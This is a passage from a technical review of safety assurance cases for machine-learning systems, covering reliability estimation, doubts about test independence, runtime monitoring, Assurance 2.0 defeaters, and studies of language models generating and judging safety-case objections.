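### Weighting failures by expected use

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, make the operational profile part of the calculation. They estimate the probability that a classifier, a model that assigns labels, gets the next input wrong. Their reliability assessment model has four steps:

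1. **Divide the possible inputs into small cells.** The cells are narrower than the smallest distance between examples with different labels, so that all inputs in a cell should have the same correct label.
2. **Estimate how often the next input will fall in each cell.** The method places a smooth bump over each recorded input and adds up the bumps, a technique called kernel density estimation.
3. **Estimate the share of inputs in each cell that the classifier gets wrong.** The method draws random inputs from the cell and compares the classifier's answers with the correct label. If the cell contains no recorded example, the method uses the label that the classifier itself gives most often there. If recorded examples in the cell have different labels, the method counts every input in the cell as wrong.
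4. **Combine the cells.** The method multiplies each cell's failure share by its probability of use and adds the results. It also combines the uncertainties in the estimates to give an upper bound.

The result is λ = Σ Opᵢλᵢ, where Opᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in cell i and λᵢ is the share of inputs in that cell that the classifier gets wrong. Suppose the classifier fails on 0.1% of easy inputs and 5% of hard ones. Then λ is 0.0059 if 10% of inputs are hard and 0.0157 if 30% are, although the classifier hasn't changed.

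Dong and colleagues state seven assumptions and discuss each one:

| Assumption | Their assessment |
|---|---|
| Inputs with different correct labels are a minimum distance apart, and the data are enough to estimate it | Hard to estimate, so engineers should update it as labelled data arrive |
| The dataset follows the operational profile | Often false, because developers balance training data, but experts or records of similar products can help to correct it |
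| All inputs in a small enough cell have the same correct label | Follows from the minimum distance |
| The classifier does better than random guessing in every cell | A strong assumption if there are regions where the model performs very badly |
| Inputs are spread evenly within a cell | Probably common, but the safety case must justify it |
| The estimates for different cells are independent | Hard to justify in practice, and made mainly to keep the mathematics manageable |
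| For images, the choice of which cells to sample causes most of the uncertainty | Arguable if the other estimates are fairly reliable and the sample is small compared with the dataset |

New data can refute the assumption about minimum distance but can't confirm it. The smallest distance in a dataset can only stay the same or shrink as examples are added, so an estimate from limited data tends to be too large.

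The results on three artificial datasets raise a question about the method. In each dataset, the classifier has to tell apart two kinds of points in a square.

| Dataset | Error rate on test points | Estimated probability of error in use |
|---|---|---|
| Main example | 0.0180 | 0.0049 |
| Sparse data | 0.0800 | 0.0083 |
| Dense data | 0.0079 | 0.0052 |

If the test points follow the operational profile, both columns estimate the same probability and should be close. But with sparse data, the method's estimate is about a tenth of the test error. Dong and colleagues attribute the gap to the classifiers' high robustness, meaning that small changes to an input rarely change the answer, but that answer can still be wrong. The rule for empty cells probably contributes to the gap, because it relies on the classifier's own vote, so an empty cell that the classifier gets entirely wrong is counted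 as entirely correct. This would also explain why the columns are closest when the data are dense and fewer cells are empty.

The printed upper bounds are also doubtful. For the main example, Dong and colleagues give a variance of 0.000004 and a 97.5% upper bound of 0.0049, but their formula gives about 0.009 with that variance. The printed bound fits only if the column headed "variance" contains standard deviations.

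For images, there are far too many cells to examine them all. Dong and colleagues compress each image into a few numbers (eight for the underwater vehicle), estimate the pattern of use from those numbers, and test a random sample of cells around images they already have. Situations that nobody has photographed therefore have no weight in the result.

Dong and colleagues tried this on two vehicles, comparing ordinary training with adversarial training, in which developers train the model on images altered to mislead it. The first was a simulated underwater vehicle that had to recognise six objects in a tank, including a pipe, an oil barrel and its docking cage. Adversarial training reduced the estimated probability of misclassification, although average precision on test images fell from 0.92 to 0.85. The second was a physical ground vehicle that recognised five traffic signs. Its precision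 fell from 0.99 to 0.80, and for the one-way sign from 0.99 to 0.52. They concluded that adversarial training can harm reliability if it reduces ordinary accuracy too much.

The trials show that engineers can apply the method to realistic images and use it to compare models. Neither vehicle study compares the estimate with the number of errors on later missions, so they provide little evidence that the estimate is accurate.

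### Doubting independence instead of assuming it

Engineers can rely less on an untestable premise by replacing it with a weaker one. Burton suggests requiring a car to detect all obstacles, human or not. The safety case then needs no agreed definition of a pedestrian, although the car may stop for objects it could safely have driven past.

The assumption that tests are independent is harder to give up because the usual statistical methods for testing depend on it. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) mention the common justification that the software and its surroundings effectively reset between widely spaced demands. They still call any such statistical model a "postulate", and show how an assessor can include doubt about it in the calculation.

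They use conservative Bayesian inference. In ordinary Bayesian inference, the assessor assigns a probability to each possible failure rate before testing, then updates these probabilities using the test results. Few people can honestly give so much detail. In the conservative version, the assessor states only a few beliefs. Many complete sets of probabilities fit those beliefs, and the method uses the set that gives the lowest confidence in the claim after testing.

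A simplified example shows how doubting independence can weaken a safety case. The claim is that the robot hits a shelf in at most one run in 1,000. The engineers think that no robot of this type does better than one in 10,000, and they give theirs a 0.5 probability of being that good. They don't specify how the other 0.5 is distributed. The robot then completes 5,000 runs without hitting anything.

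1. In the worst case, the other 0.5 lies just above one in 1,000. The claim is false there, but a clean record is as likely as it can be when the claim is false.
2. If the runs are independent, the probability of a clean record is 0.607 for the good robot and 0.0067 for the bad one.
3. Confidence in the claim is therefore 0.607/(0.607 + 0.0067), or 0.989.

Suppose the engineers think there is a 0.05 probability that the runs were completely dependent. Perhaps they all took place in one dry week, and the same conditions made them all succeed or all fail. A bad robot would then have a clean record with a probability of 0.999. The engineers haven't said whether this doubt applies to a good robot or a bad one, so the worst case assigns all of it to the bad one. Confidence becomes 0.5 × 0.607 divided by (0.5 × 0.607 + 0.45 × 0.0067 + 0.05 × 0.999), or 0.851.

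| Runs without a collision | Confidence if the runs are certainly independent | Confidence with a 5% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.711 | 0.677 |
| 5,000 | 0.989 | 0.851 |
| 10,000 | 0.9999 | 0.786 |
| 20,000 | over 0.9999 | 0.575 |

With the 5% doubt, no number of clean runs raises confidence above about 0.85. Past some point, more clean runs lower it, because a good robot should have hit something about twice in 20,000 runs, and a perfect record is then some evidence that the runs were not independent. A smaller doubt lowers confidence less. After 5,000 runs, confidence is 0.958 with a 1% doubt and 0.986 with a 0.1% doubt.

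*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), by the same two researchers, reports a related effect, that a system without failures can deserve less confidence than one with some. In the example, one collision in 5,000 runs rules out complete dependence, under which the runs would all have succeeded or all have failed. The lowest possible confidence is therefore 0.89 with one collision, compared with 0.85 with none. The paper concludes that, depending on the case, assuming independence can make almost no difference or one far too large to ignore.

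With this method, the engineers therefore don't need to be certain of independence, but they still have to judge how much to doubt it. In the example, they also assume that the robot's future failure rate will be the same as in the tests.

### Watching a premise in operation

Engineers can also monitor a premise after the system enters service. UL 4600, a safety standard for self-driving vehicles and other autonomous products, calls for safety performance indicators. An indicator is a measured quantity with a threshold, linked to a claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the engineers have evidence that the claim is false and must act on it.

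For the robot, an indicator could be the number of runs in each block of 100 in which the position error exceeds the 12-centimetre bound. The expected number is about one. If the engineers set the alarm at four and the runs are independent, about 2% of blocks will cause a false alarm while the rate is still 1%. If the rate jumps to 5%, the alarm comes after about 135 runs on average, and if it jumps only to 2%, after about 700. A lower threshold would shorten these delays but cause more false alarms.

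Fenn, Hawkins and Nicholson (2024), in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Arguments*, propose marking in the safety case where such checks are needed. They place an operational claim point, drawn as a black square like an assurance claim point, wherever the design argument depends on something that happens in service. The square links to a separate argument for the people who operate the system.

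Fenn and colleagues use the insulin pump of Hawkins and colleagues as their main example, and add an argument that patients will continue to use the pump as its designers expected. In hospitals, the argument relies on written procedures and audits. At home, it relies on training and check-ups, which happen every three months for children and newly diagnosed patients and every 12 months for established patients. An established patient could therefore use the pump wrongly for almost a year before a check-up reveals the mistake. In the paper's aircraft example, staff review maintenance logs before every flight. Fenn and colleagues present these examples as illustrations and leave testing the idea with designers and operators to future work.

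Another operational claim point in the pump example covers the list of hazards, and requires an argument that people will identify new hazards that arise in use. Paterson and colleagues report a case from the deployment of an AI system for diagnosing prostate cancer. People found that the system could detect cancer correctly but mark too little of the affected tissue, a hazard that the original analysis had missed. The discovery led the team to reconsider the analysis.

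### What a monitor can detect, and how late

How quickly a monitor can detect a false premise depends on what it has to measure.

| Premise | What a monitor can measure | When it can give a warning |
|---|---|---|
| The expected pattern of use is known | The inputs themselves, without labels | Once enough new inputs have arrived |
| The data are representative | Changes in inputs, or errors once the right answers are known | After enough unusual inputs or errors |
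| The labels are correct | Disagreements with a separate source, such as a map or a second person | When somebody makes the comparison |
| The tests are independent | Errors that occur in clusters | After many errors |
| The list of hazards is complete | Events that fit no listed hazard | After such an event |

The robot is fairly easy to monitor because its sensors show after each run how wrong the predicted position was. A stop-sign detector gets no such feedback, since a car that misses a sign has no record of it. The detector's developers need a map, another sensor or a person to provide the right answer. If the person follows the same mistaken labelling rule as the people who labelled the training data, comparing the detector's output with that person's answers won't reveal the mistake.

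Rare failures are a harder problem. If a failure rate rises from one in a billion hours to one in a million, the average wait for the first failure is still a million hours, and the first sign of the increase may be an accident. Engineers can watch for more common events instead, such as near misses or position errors above 20 centimetres, but they must also assume that these events become more frequent before accidents do.

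A monitor cannot check some premises, such as the one about floor friction, because the robot does not record the necessary data. A safety rule can also prevent engineers from collecting evidence. After floor work, the robot stays parked until the engineers recalibrate it, so its operating record contains no runs that show whether the old error bound would have held on a new floor.

Even a good monitor raises an alarm only after the premise has started to fail. At a miss rate of 5%, the robot makes about 135 runs before the alarm, and during those runs its safety depends on the 30-centimetre clearance. AMLAS therefore calls for a way to recover when a monitor finds a violation, such as switching to another component or a safer mode. If the first failure could be catastrophic, recovery may come too late, so the engineers need good reasons to believe the premise before the system starts operating.

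## From 2020: Assurance 2.0 and the recording of doubts that remain

Before a system starts operating, somebody has to decide whether to rely on its untested premises. Assurance 2.0, which Bloomfield and Rushby have developed since 2020, makes that decision and the reasons for it part of the safety case.

In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) keep Rushby's earlier demand that reasoning steps be deductive wherever possible, so that the narrower claims together guarantee the broader one. They object that a step which makes the broader claim only likely contains an unnamed doubt. If a safety case says a system is "probably" safe because its designers have controlled every listed hazard, a reviewer can't tell whether the doubt is about a missed hazard, two hazards occurring together or something else.

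A sideclaim closes this gap by stating the conditions under which the step is sound. For the hazards, the sideclaim is that the analysts have found them all and that the argument covers them singly and in combination. If W is the sideclaim, S the narrower claims and C the broader one, the step is "if W, then S implies C". This is logically the same as "W and S together imply C", so a sideclaim needs as much support as any other claim and has a separate name only to show readers its purpose.

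Assurance 2.0 has five kinds of step, to spare writers a bewildering choice:

| Step | What it does | Example for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Concretion | Makes a vague claim precise | "Safe in the aisles" becomes "the next run's error exceeds 30 centimetres with a probability of at most 0.01" |
| Decomposition | Divides a claim into parts | Position error and braking distance |
| Substitution | Supports a claim about one thing with a claim about another | From the recorded scores to the next run |
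| Calculation | Works out one value from others | Braking distance from speed and load |
| Evidence incorporation | Connects evidence to a claim about what somebody measured | The 990th smallest score is 12 centimetres |

Evidence normally enters a safety case in two steps, first as a claim about something measured and then as a claim about something useful. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) illustrates the difference with American warplanes in the Second World War. Returning aircraft had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines, which seemed a reason to armour the fuselage. The statistician Abraham Wald concluded that aircraft with heavy engine damage had not come back, and advised putting the armour where there were no holes. The measurements were correct, but the argument for armouring the fuselage relied on an unwritten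 premise that the returning aircraft represented all of them. Counting more holes in the survivors could not have tested that premise.

For the robot, the measured claim is that the 990th smallest score is 12 centimetres, and the useful claim is about the next run. The ranking rule justifies the step from the first claim to the second. Bloomfield and Rushby would keep the rule's proof outside the argument as a "theory" that specialists check separately, but the safety case must still show that the theory applies. The sideclaim is therefore that the calibration runs and the next run are exchangeable, apart from changes that multiply the error by at most 2.5.

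### Where an argument can end

Bloomfield and Rushby require every branch of the argument to end in evidence, an assumption, a reference to a separate case, or a defeater that the writers have accepted as a residual doubt.

The rules in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* give each claim one of three values: true, false or unsupported. A claim with nothing beneath it is unsupported unless the writers have marked it as an assumption, which counts as true. An accepted residual doubt counts as false, so the argument continues as if nobody had raised it. In an ordinary reasoning step, the broader claim is true only if the sideclaim and all the narrower claims are true.

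The robot's engineers might hope to end their branch with evidence from the test that found no change in the recorded scores. Bloomfield and Rushby judge evidence with confirmation measures. One of these, from the statistician I. J. Good, is the logarithm of P(E | C)/P(E | not C), which compares how probable the evidence E is if the claim C is true and if it is false. If the test has a 0.99 probability of finding no change when nothing has changed, and a 0.05 probability when wear has already doubled the errors, the ratio is about 20, so the result is good evidence against wear of that size. But a new floor laid tonight can't affect scores already recorded, so for that change the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0. In Assurance 2.0, a measure near zero leaves the useful claim unsupported.

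An empty work calendar supports the premise about tonight better than any analysis of the scores can, because the calendar is much more likely to be empty if nobody is coming to lay a floor than if somebody is. The calendar doesn't help with changes that nobody would put in it.

### How a defeater is handled

Assurance 2.0 treats each step as sound until somebody attaches a defeater to it. The process then goes as follows:

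1. **Somebody raises a doubt.** It can be as vague as "something seems to be missing here", and it can point at any claim, step, item of evidence or other defeater.
2. **The doubt takes effect immediately.** The claim it affects becomes unsupported, and so does every claim above that depends on it.
3. **Somebody investigates.** They make the doubt more specific and attach an argument for or against it.
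4. **If the defeater turns out to be right, the engineers change the argument, and perhaps the robot too.** They can then mark the defeater as addressed and keep it as a comment for later reviewers.
5. **If it is a false alarm, they refute it.** They can use evidence against it, or attach a second defeater to the first one or to a claim beneath it. If the second defeater holds, the first stops counting and the main argument recovers.
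6. **If it is right but its risk is small enough, they can accept it as a residual doubt,** with a written reason.

A correct defeater usually leaves a claim unsupported, but doesn't show that it is false. Inferring that a claim is false because its support has failed is the fallacy of denying the antecedent. An exact defeater is the exception because it is the negation of the claim, so if it is correct, the claim is false.

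*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation* has an example about a newly installed electric light. The top claim, that the light is in order, rests on the bulb, the switch and the wiring each being in order, and on a sideclaim that nothing else needs checking. A reviewer raises the defeater that each part may work now but soon fail. A second defeater answers this for the bulb, which is an LED with a long life. Nobody has answered it for the switch or the wiring, so the reviewer's defeater is still unresolved, and both the sideclaim and the top claim are unsupported. The remedy is to revise the top claim to cover a stated period and pattern of use, and then to argue separately about the present and the future. The robot has the same gap between evidence about the present and a claim about the future, but its engineers can't close it by fitting a longer-lasting part.

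By these rules, the Nimrod's open hazards would have left its top claim unsupported. People could still have signed the safety case, but not presented it as complete. The CLARISSA software that supports the method did not yet handle refutations in May 2024, and Bloomfield and Rushby say the practical side of finding and managing defeaters needs more evaluation.

### Accepting a doubt

Bloomfield and Rushby's main example of a residual doubt is a system that can tolerate two faults. Past missions suggest that this is enough, but a third fault is always possible. The writers of the safety case could add an assumption that there will be no more than two faults, and give it a probability. Or they could attach a defeater stating that the step is not deductive, and then accept the defeater. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer the defeater because the writers then acknowledge the concern more openly.

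When assessors check the logic, they ignore residual doubts, so the writers have to show that this does no harm. They estimate the risk, which is the probability that the doubt leads to a failure multiplied by the cost of that failure, and they use the worst case for both. The result puts the doubt into one of four groups:

- **Significant:** the risk of this doubt alone is above the threshold for concern. The writers must remove or reduce it.
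- **Minor:** the risk is below the threshold, but many such doubts together could exceed it. Ten might be acceptable and 100 not.
- **Manageable:** the writers have counted a class of minor doubts, and their total risk is below the threshold.
- **Negligible:** even many doubts of this kind would stay below the threshold together. Warnings about programming style are an example.

Only manageable and negligible doubts may remain at the final assessment. A suspicion that a step is wrong, rather than incomplete, can never be a residual doubt.

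Bloomfield and Rushby give no figure for the threshold and leave both it and the risks to the best efforts of experts. They admit that some risks are hard to estimate. For example, an automatic code checker may produce hundreds of warnings that people must judge. Nobody can say what harm one wrong judgement would do, so engineers may only be able to collect statistics on how often people judge wrongly.

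An assessor makes the final decision and records it in a sentencing statement. The assessor first judges that the system is adequately safe, that it is unsafe, or that the case is insufficient to decide, and then gives reasons under suggested headings. These include understanding the system and what is at stake, finding a clear line of reasoning from evidence to claim, having actively looked for doubts, and having considered bias. Under another heading, the assessor names evidence that could disprove the case. For the robot, this might be an unexplained position error of more than 30 centimetres. None of the headings is specifically for residual doubts, so an assessor who has accepted some should list them and give the reasons for accepting them.

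### Challenges in GSN

The Safety-Critical Systems Club gave GSN a similar device in 2021, with Haddon-Cave's criticism of biased safety cases in mind. A dashed arrow with an open head means "challenges" and can run from a goal or a solution to any element or link in the diagram, including another challenge. When a challenge succeeds, the writers draw a cross over whatever it defeats. The robot's engineers could write "a contractor may lay a new floor" as a goal and draw the arrow from it to the oval containing their exchangeability assumption. This would put Toulmin's rebuttal next to the assumption it challenges.

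GSN has no fixed rule for how a defeat affects the rest of the diagram. According to *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation*, its users leave this to expert judgement and decide for themselves whether to keep challenges in the final version. An open challenge to an assumption at the bottom of the diagram therefore need not change anything at the top. The Club's summary of the new symbols also lists no symbol for a challenge that the writers have accepted, so engineers who use GSN have to explain the acceptance in words, for instance in a confidence argument.

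### The robot's premise, recorded in three ways

In Assurance 2.0, the robot's engineers can record their premise as a sideclaim, as an assumption or as a residual doubt.

| Record | What they write | Value of the claim it supports | What they commit themselves to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sideclaim | "The runs are exchangeable, apart from changes that multiply the error by at most 2.5" | Unsupported until the sideclaim has support | Finding that support |
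| Assumption | The same sentence, marked as an assumption | True | Believing it, and giving a credible reason |
| Residual doubt | "An unforeseen change may multiply the error by more than 2.5", accepted as a defeater | True | Showing that the risk is tolerable if the doubt is right |

(The third column supposes that the rest of the argument is in order.)

An argument can't stop at a sideclaim. The engineers can support part of it with the wheel trial and the rule about floor work, but they have to treat the rest as an assumption or a residual doubt. The top claim comes out true either way, so a reader who looks only at the result can't tell which they chose.

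When nobody can test a premise, recording it as a residual doubt is usually more useful than recording it as an assumption. If it is recorded as an assumption, a reviewer can ask why the engineers believe it, and they have little to say about unforeseen changes. If it is recorded as a residual doubt, the reviewer can ask what happens if the premise is wrong, which the engineers can study by driving the robot into a shelf.

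### Can the risk of an untestable premise be negligible?

Suppose the company will accept an expected loss of £5 per run from unforeseen changes, and a collision with a shelf costs £2,000. The probability that such a change causes a collision on the next run must then be at most 5/2,000, or 1 in 400. If a falling shelf could hurt somebody, and the company puts the cost of a collision at £2 million, the limit is 1 in 400,000.

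Under the calculation used for civil aircraft, about 1,200 runs without a collision would support the first limit with 95% confidence, and about 1.2 million would support the second. But the calculation is valid only if the collision rate does not change between past and future runs, which is nearly the same as the premise in doubt. No number of past runs can therefore show on its own that the risk is negligible.

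The engineers have more control over the cost. If they could reduce the cost of a collision to £3 of lost time, the expected loss would be at most £3 per run, even if every run ended in a collision. The doubt would then be below the threshold without anyone needing to test the premise.

This argument relies on the claim that collisions do little damage, which must not depend on the same premise. A bumper that triggers the brakes is poor support for that claim, since a slippery new floor could cause the collision and also weaken the braking. A low top speed is better. A loaded robot of 200 kilograms moving at 0.3 metres per second has 9 joules of energy, about as much as a one-kilogram bag gains by falling 90 centimetres. The energy depends on weight and speed, not on the floor. The engineers can test whether the shelves withstand such a blow, and they can limit the speed with a device that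 doesn't use the world model.

Bloomfield and Rushby mention a similar option of placing components that nobody can show to be trustworthy in a design where they need little or no trust. They add that if a system uses machine learning, finding reasons to believe in it after it is built may be infeasible, because such systems lack the structure that could supply those reasons.

When a failure would be catastrophic, engineers can't make its consequences small, so they have to show that its probability is tiny. This takes strong domain knowledge, such as knowledge of a physical limit on what can change. If they have only argument without such knowledge, they can't honestly call the risk negligible, and the rules of Assurance 2.0 don't allow them to accept the doubt as residual.

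### Can such a case be indefeasible?

Under Assurance 2.0, a finished argument should be indefeasible. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation* defines this as a judgement so strong that "no credible new information would change it". Rushby (2020), in *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases*, takes the idea from the philosophy of knowledge and explains it with an example from Bertrand Russell. Alice looks at a clock that reads two and believes that it is two o'clock. She is right, although the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Her belief is not indefeasible, because she would lose her reason for it if she learned that the clock had stopped.

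A warehouse robot's engineers could be in Alice's position. The robot might finish a year without a collision because nobody happened to alter the floor. The engineers' trust in the error bound would have been correct, but one conversation with a contractor could have led them to abandon it.

Rushby divides defeaters of evidence into two types. Graduated defeaters arise because evidence is always partial, and engineers can manage them by collecting more evidence. Noetic defeaters undermine the whole basis of the evidence and must be eliminated, as when the testers used the wrong version of the software. Having only 999 calibration runs is a graduated defeater. A failure of exchangeability seems to be noetic, because another 9,000 runs from the old floor would not help. The robot's argument would therefore fail the standard of 2020, which required every defeater to be defeated.

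The later papers are more lenient. Bloomfield and Rushby's account of indefeasibility allows doubts to remain, but only if the writers have identified them and are confident that they will not change the decision. Whether the robot meets this standard depends on its design. If it moves slowly enough to do no damage, the engineers would keep running it even after news of an unexpected change, so the decision to run it is indefeasible as far as this doubt is concerned. The decision is not indefeasible if the robot moves fast among people, because the same news would make the engineers park it.

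Rushby leaves a way around this conclusion. He recognises that nobody knows everything, and adds that "more realistically" the test is whether people can imagine any information that would change their minds. A team that has searched hard could still claim to pass, since nobody can describe a change that nobody has thought of. But "indefeasible" would then describe how well the team had searched, not how the warehouse will behave, and most readers would misunderstand it. The fast robot's engineers would do better to write that their argument is sound apart from a stated doubt about unforeseen changes, and let the assessor decide whether that is acceptable.

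Rushby writes that assurance depends on considering every possible contingency, so people must be able to know and list them all. He thinks this is possible for conventional aircraft but difficult with opaque learned software and busy roads. He suggests gathering and evaluating some of the evidence while the system is running.

### Must safety arguments be deductive?

Some researchers hold that safety arguments are inherently inductive, meaning that the evidence can only make the conclusion likely. In their view, systems are too complex and the world too uncertain for the arguments to be deductive.

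A good reason for this view comes from an argument by the philosopher Carl Hempel, which Rushby discusses. The law of thermal expansion is that a metal bar's change in length is proportional to its change in temperature. This is true only if nothing rigid encases the bar, nobody is hammering one end flat, and an endless list of other conditions holds. If physicists can't finish the list for a metal bar, engineers are unlikely to finish one for a warehouse. An inductivist can add that the demand for deduction is too easy to meet. Adding the sideclaim "nothing else matters" can make a step deductive, but it leaves the doubt as large as before and makes the argument look more certain than it is.

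Rushby concedes that nobody can be sure of having listed every condition. He still prefers deductive steps, mainly because inductive steps have no standard for how large the gap between the narrower claims and the broader one may be, and because they allow uncertainty anywhere in the argument. Deductive steps move that uncertainty to places where people can assess it. For example, doubt about whether a list of hazards is complete becomes a question about the method of hazard analysis, how carefully the analysts used it and how well it has worked before. Stating a condition also shows reviewers exactly what to challenge. Rushby notes that some philosophers reject Hempel's argument.

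His point about weighing uncertainty is weakest for a premise that cannot be tested. Engineers can judge a standard method of hazard analysis by its past successes and failures, but they have no such record for a list of everything that could change in one particular warehouse. They can report how carefully they searched for possible changes, but this is only indirect evidence about the warehouse floor.

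In practice the two sides mostly agree. Rushby accepts that the conclusion of a deductive safety argument is only plausible, because its premises are only plausible. He recommends treating unfinished arguments as inductive, and Assurance 2.0 allows some inductive steps in finished ones. The disagreement is largely about what to write down. An inductive version of the robot's argument might be "the error will probably stay within the clearance, because future runs should resemble past ones". The deductive version is that the error will stay within the clearance with a probability of at least 0.99, provided that the runs are exchangeable apart from changes that multiply the error by at most 2.5. The deductive version is better because a mechanic can compare 2.5 with the effect of worn wheels, and a reviewer can ask about ice. But the improvement comes from the figure of 2.5, since "provided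 that nothing important changes" would make the step just as deductive, and a reviewer would learn no more from it than from "probably".

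## From 2023: how well people and language models find unstated assumptions

A safety case can't record an assumption that nobody has noticed, whatever notation it uses. For example, a reviewer can ask about ice on the warehouse floor only if somebody has noticed that the error bound depends on the floor. Since 2023, researchers have classified the doubts that experts raise and tested whether language models can generate them too.

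### A classification of published doubts

A checklist of doubts ("defeaters") that other teams have raised might help engineers notice their own. For *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025), Gohar, Hunter and colleagues searched the literature from 2004 to 2024 for safety arguments with defeaters. Many papers included part of a safety case but no defeaters. The team found six suitable arguments from ten papers, including its own arguments for small drones. Two researchers labelled the defeaters independently, and the team merged the labels into seven categories.

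| Category | What is wrong | Drone example |
|---|---|---|
| Logical fallacy | The reasoning | Two one-minute flights went well, so the battery will last for eight minutes |
| Contextual | Conditions in use differ from those expected | Strong wind drains the battery |
| Evidence validity | The data or tests | The wind tests did not include turbulence |
| Requirements | A requirement is missing, wrong or out of date | The interference detector can't detect new kinds of wireless signal |
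| Structural | The design | There is no backup transmitter |
| Adversarial | Somebody intends harm | Somebody jams the radio link |
| Uncertainty | Knowledge is incomplete, or conditions vary at random | An unforeseen phenomenon makes the drone misidentify an obstacle |

The paper doesn't report how many defeaters there were, in total or by category, so readers can't tell how often experts' doubts concern data or assumptions. Doubts about data mostly fall under evidence validity, which includes gaps in training data and changes in the data over time. Assumptions have no category of their own, and doubts about the robot's exchangeability premise fit at least three. A new floor is a contextual defeater, calibration runs that no longer represent the warehouse are a problem of evidence validity, and a change nobody has thought of belongs under uncertainty.

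Gohar and colleagues acknowledge such overlaps. They do little harm in a checklist, since they give engineers several chances to notice the same premise. A more serious limit is that every example comes from a doubt somebody had already thought of, which the researchers warn may reinforce known patterns. The entry for "unknown unknowns" reminds engineers that they may have missed something, but doesn't help them work out what. The researchers tried the taxonomy on their own safety case for a system that authorises drone flights, but left user studies for later, so nobody yet knows whether people find more unstated assumptions with the list than without it.

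### Language models as a source of doubts

The early experiments on language models tested different skills. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases*, Khakzad Shahandashti, Belle and colleagues (2023) put 22 questions about eliminative argumentation to OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. For example, the model had to name the types of defeater, or invent a claim and a defeater that rebuts it. Two researchers rated the answers from 1 (totally correct) to 5 (incorrect), and the average was 1.40. The model answered questions about the notation well, but the test did not require it to find a weakness in a real safety case.

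In *CoDefeater*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2024) did test this, using the older GPT-3.5. They took 61 claims from a safety case for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider from its own particle beams, and six claims about a drone's battery. Experts had written 103 defeaters for the first set and 20 for the second. The researchers gave the model one claim at a time, without examples or background on the system, and asked for all the defeaters it could find.

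An answer counted as correct if it matched an expert's defeater. Two of the researchers independently graded each expert defeater as fully matched, partly matched or missed. When they disagreed about whether a match was full, they recorded it as partial. The model fully matched more than half of the experts' defeaters and partly matched more than a third. It missed 17 of the 123, or about 14%.

The defeaters that GPT-3.5 missed tended to challenge an implicit assumption. One claim about the collider concerned a safety system that monitors a 10-megahertz signal and dumps the beam if the signal disappears. The experts asked whether this was the right signal to monitor, because another signal of similar frequency might make the system wrongly permit the beam. GPT-3.5 did not question the choice of signal. This suggests that the model might also miss premises like the robot's, but the evidence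 is only 17 misses. The researchers do not report how many of the 123 defeaters challenged assumptions, so the model's success rate on these is unknown.

The study also doesn't report a false-alarm rate, which matters because a model that lists enough objections will eventually match most of an expert's list. The researchers mention redundant and far-fetched suggestions, such as budget constraints. An engineer who has to read 50 objections to find a good one may stop reading.

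The experts' list was incomplete too. When the researchers kept asking about the battery, the model produced five reasonable defeaters that were not among the original 20. One was that the drone might use extra power dodging outside interference, such as attacks by birds, which do happen. Comparing a model's answers with an expert's list therefore measures agreement with the expert, not whether the model found every important premise.

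### Language models as reviewers

*LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, November 2025) used four language models to review four published GSN cases from the car, medical and computing industries. The reviews applied the GSN standard's four criteria, which are whether the argument is understandable, correctly formed, clearly expressed and convincing. The three kinds of prompt gave plain instructions, step-by-step instructions, or step-by-step instructions with an example of a finished review. Five runs of each combination of model, case, criterion and prompt produced 960 reviews.

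There was no list of known flaws to check the reviews against. Instead, one of the researchers rated every review from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) for how well it explained itself, how free it was of invented facts, and how useful it would be. The criterion closest to finding unstated assumptions is the last one, under which the models had to criticise the argument and propose defeaters. The average ratings for it, using the prompts with an example, were:

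| Model | Explanation | Freedom from invention | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.30 | 2.70 | 3.35 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.20 | 2.30 | 3.15 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.10 | 2.15 | 3.00 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.20 | 2.35 | 3.55 |

The objections from all four models were well explained but only moderately useful. A detailed explanation can make a weak objection look stronger than it is, so reviewers shouldn't judge an objection by how well it is written.

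The models also graded the safety cases. Their average grades were similar, between 2.5 and 3.75 on the five-point scale, but they disagreed about individual cases. Yu and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It ranged from −0.16 to 0.15, so a developer who wanted a good grade could have picked a model that graded their case highly.

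All four models sometimes made the simple mistake of overlooking goals that the diagram marked as undeveloped. In a safety case for a pain-relief pump, two goals shared the label G3, and Gemini reported that neither had any support, although one did. The models also criticised references to outside documents they had not been given. This problem matters for untestable premises because the relevant facts are often outside the safety case. For example, a model cannot determine from the robot's GSN diagram alone that the warehouse has hired a contractor.

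The study had no reference list of the real flaws, so it couldn't measure what share of them the models found. The models in all three experiments are also much weaker than current ones, so the scores are a poor guide to what a model could find today. More capable models would probably make fewer simple mistakes, but even a very capable reviewer would have to be told about the contractor.

### Defeater Cards

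Safety cases stay in use for years, and as staff leave and conditions change, a team can lose track of why a doubt mattered. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard form for recording each doubt. Its 16 criteria for a good record come from a review of 46 papers on safety cases and related documentation. For example, a record should include the premises behind the doubt, the expertise of the people who raised it, and the events that should prompt someone to reconsider it.

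The card groups this information under six questions. One of the two published examples is about a drone that flies beyond its pilot's line of sight and must detect and avoid other aircraft.

| Question | What the writers record | Drone card |
|---|---|---|
| What? | The claim, the doubt and its source | The drone reliably detects all nearby airborne hazards, but its sensors sometimes disagree and it switches between "avoid" and "ignore". Simulated trials and real flights in Arizona revealed this |
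| Why? | The reason, underlying assumptions and severity | Combining badly calibrated sensors can make errors worse. Sensor noise is stationary across environments. Severity is moderate to high |
| Who? | Relevant expertise and any automatic tools | Safety, machine perception and aviation rules |
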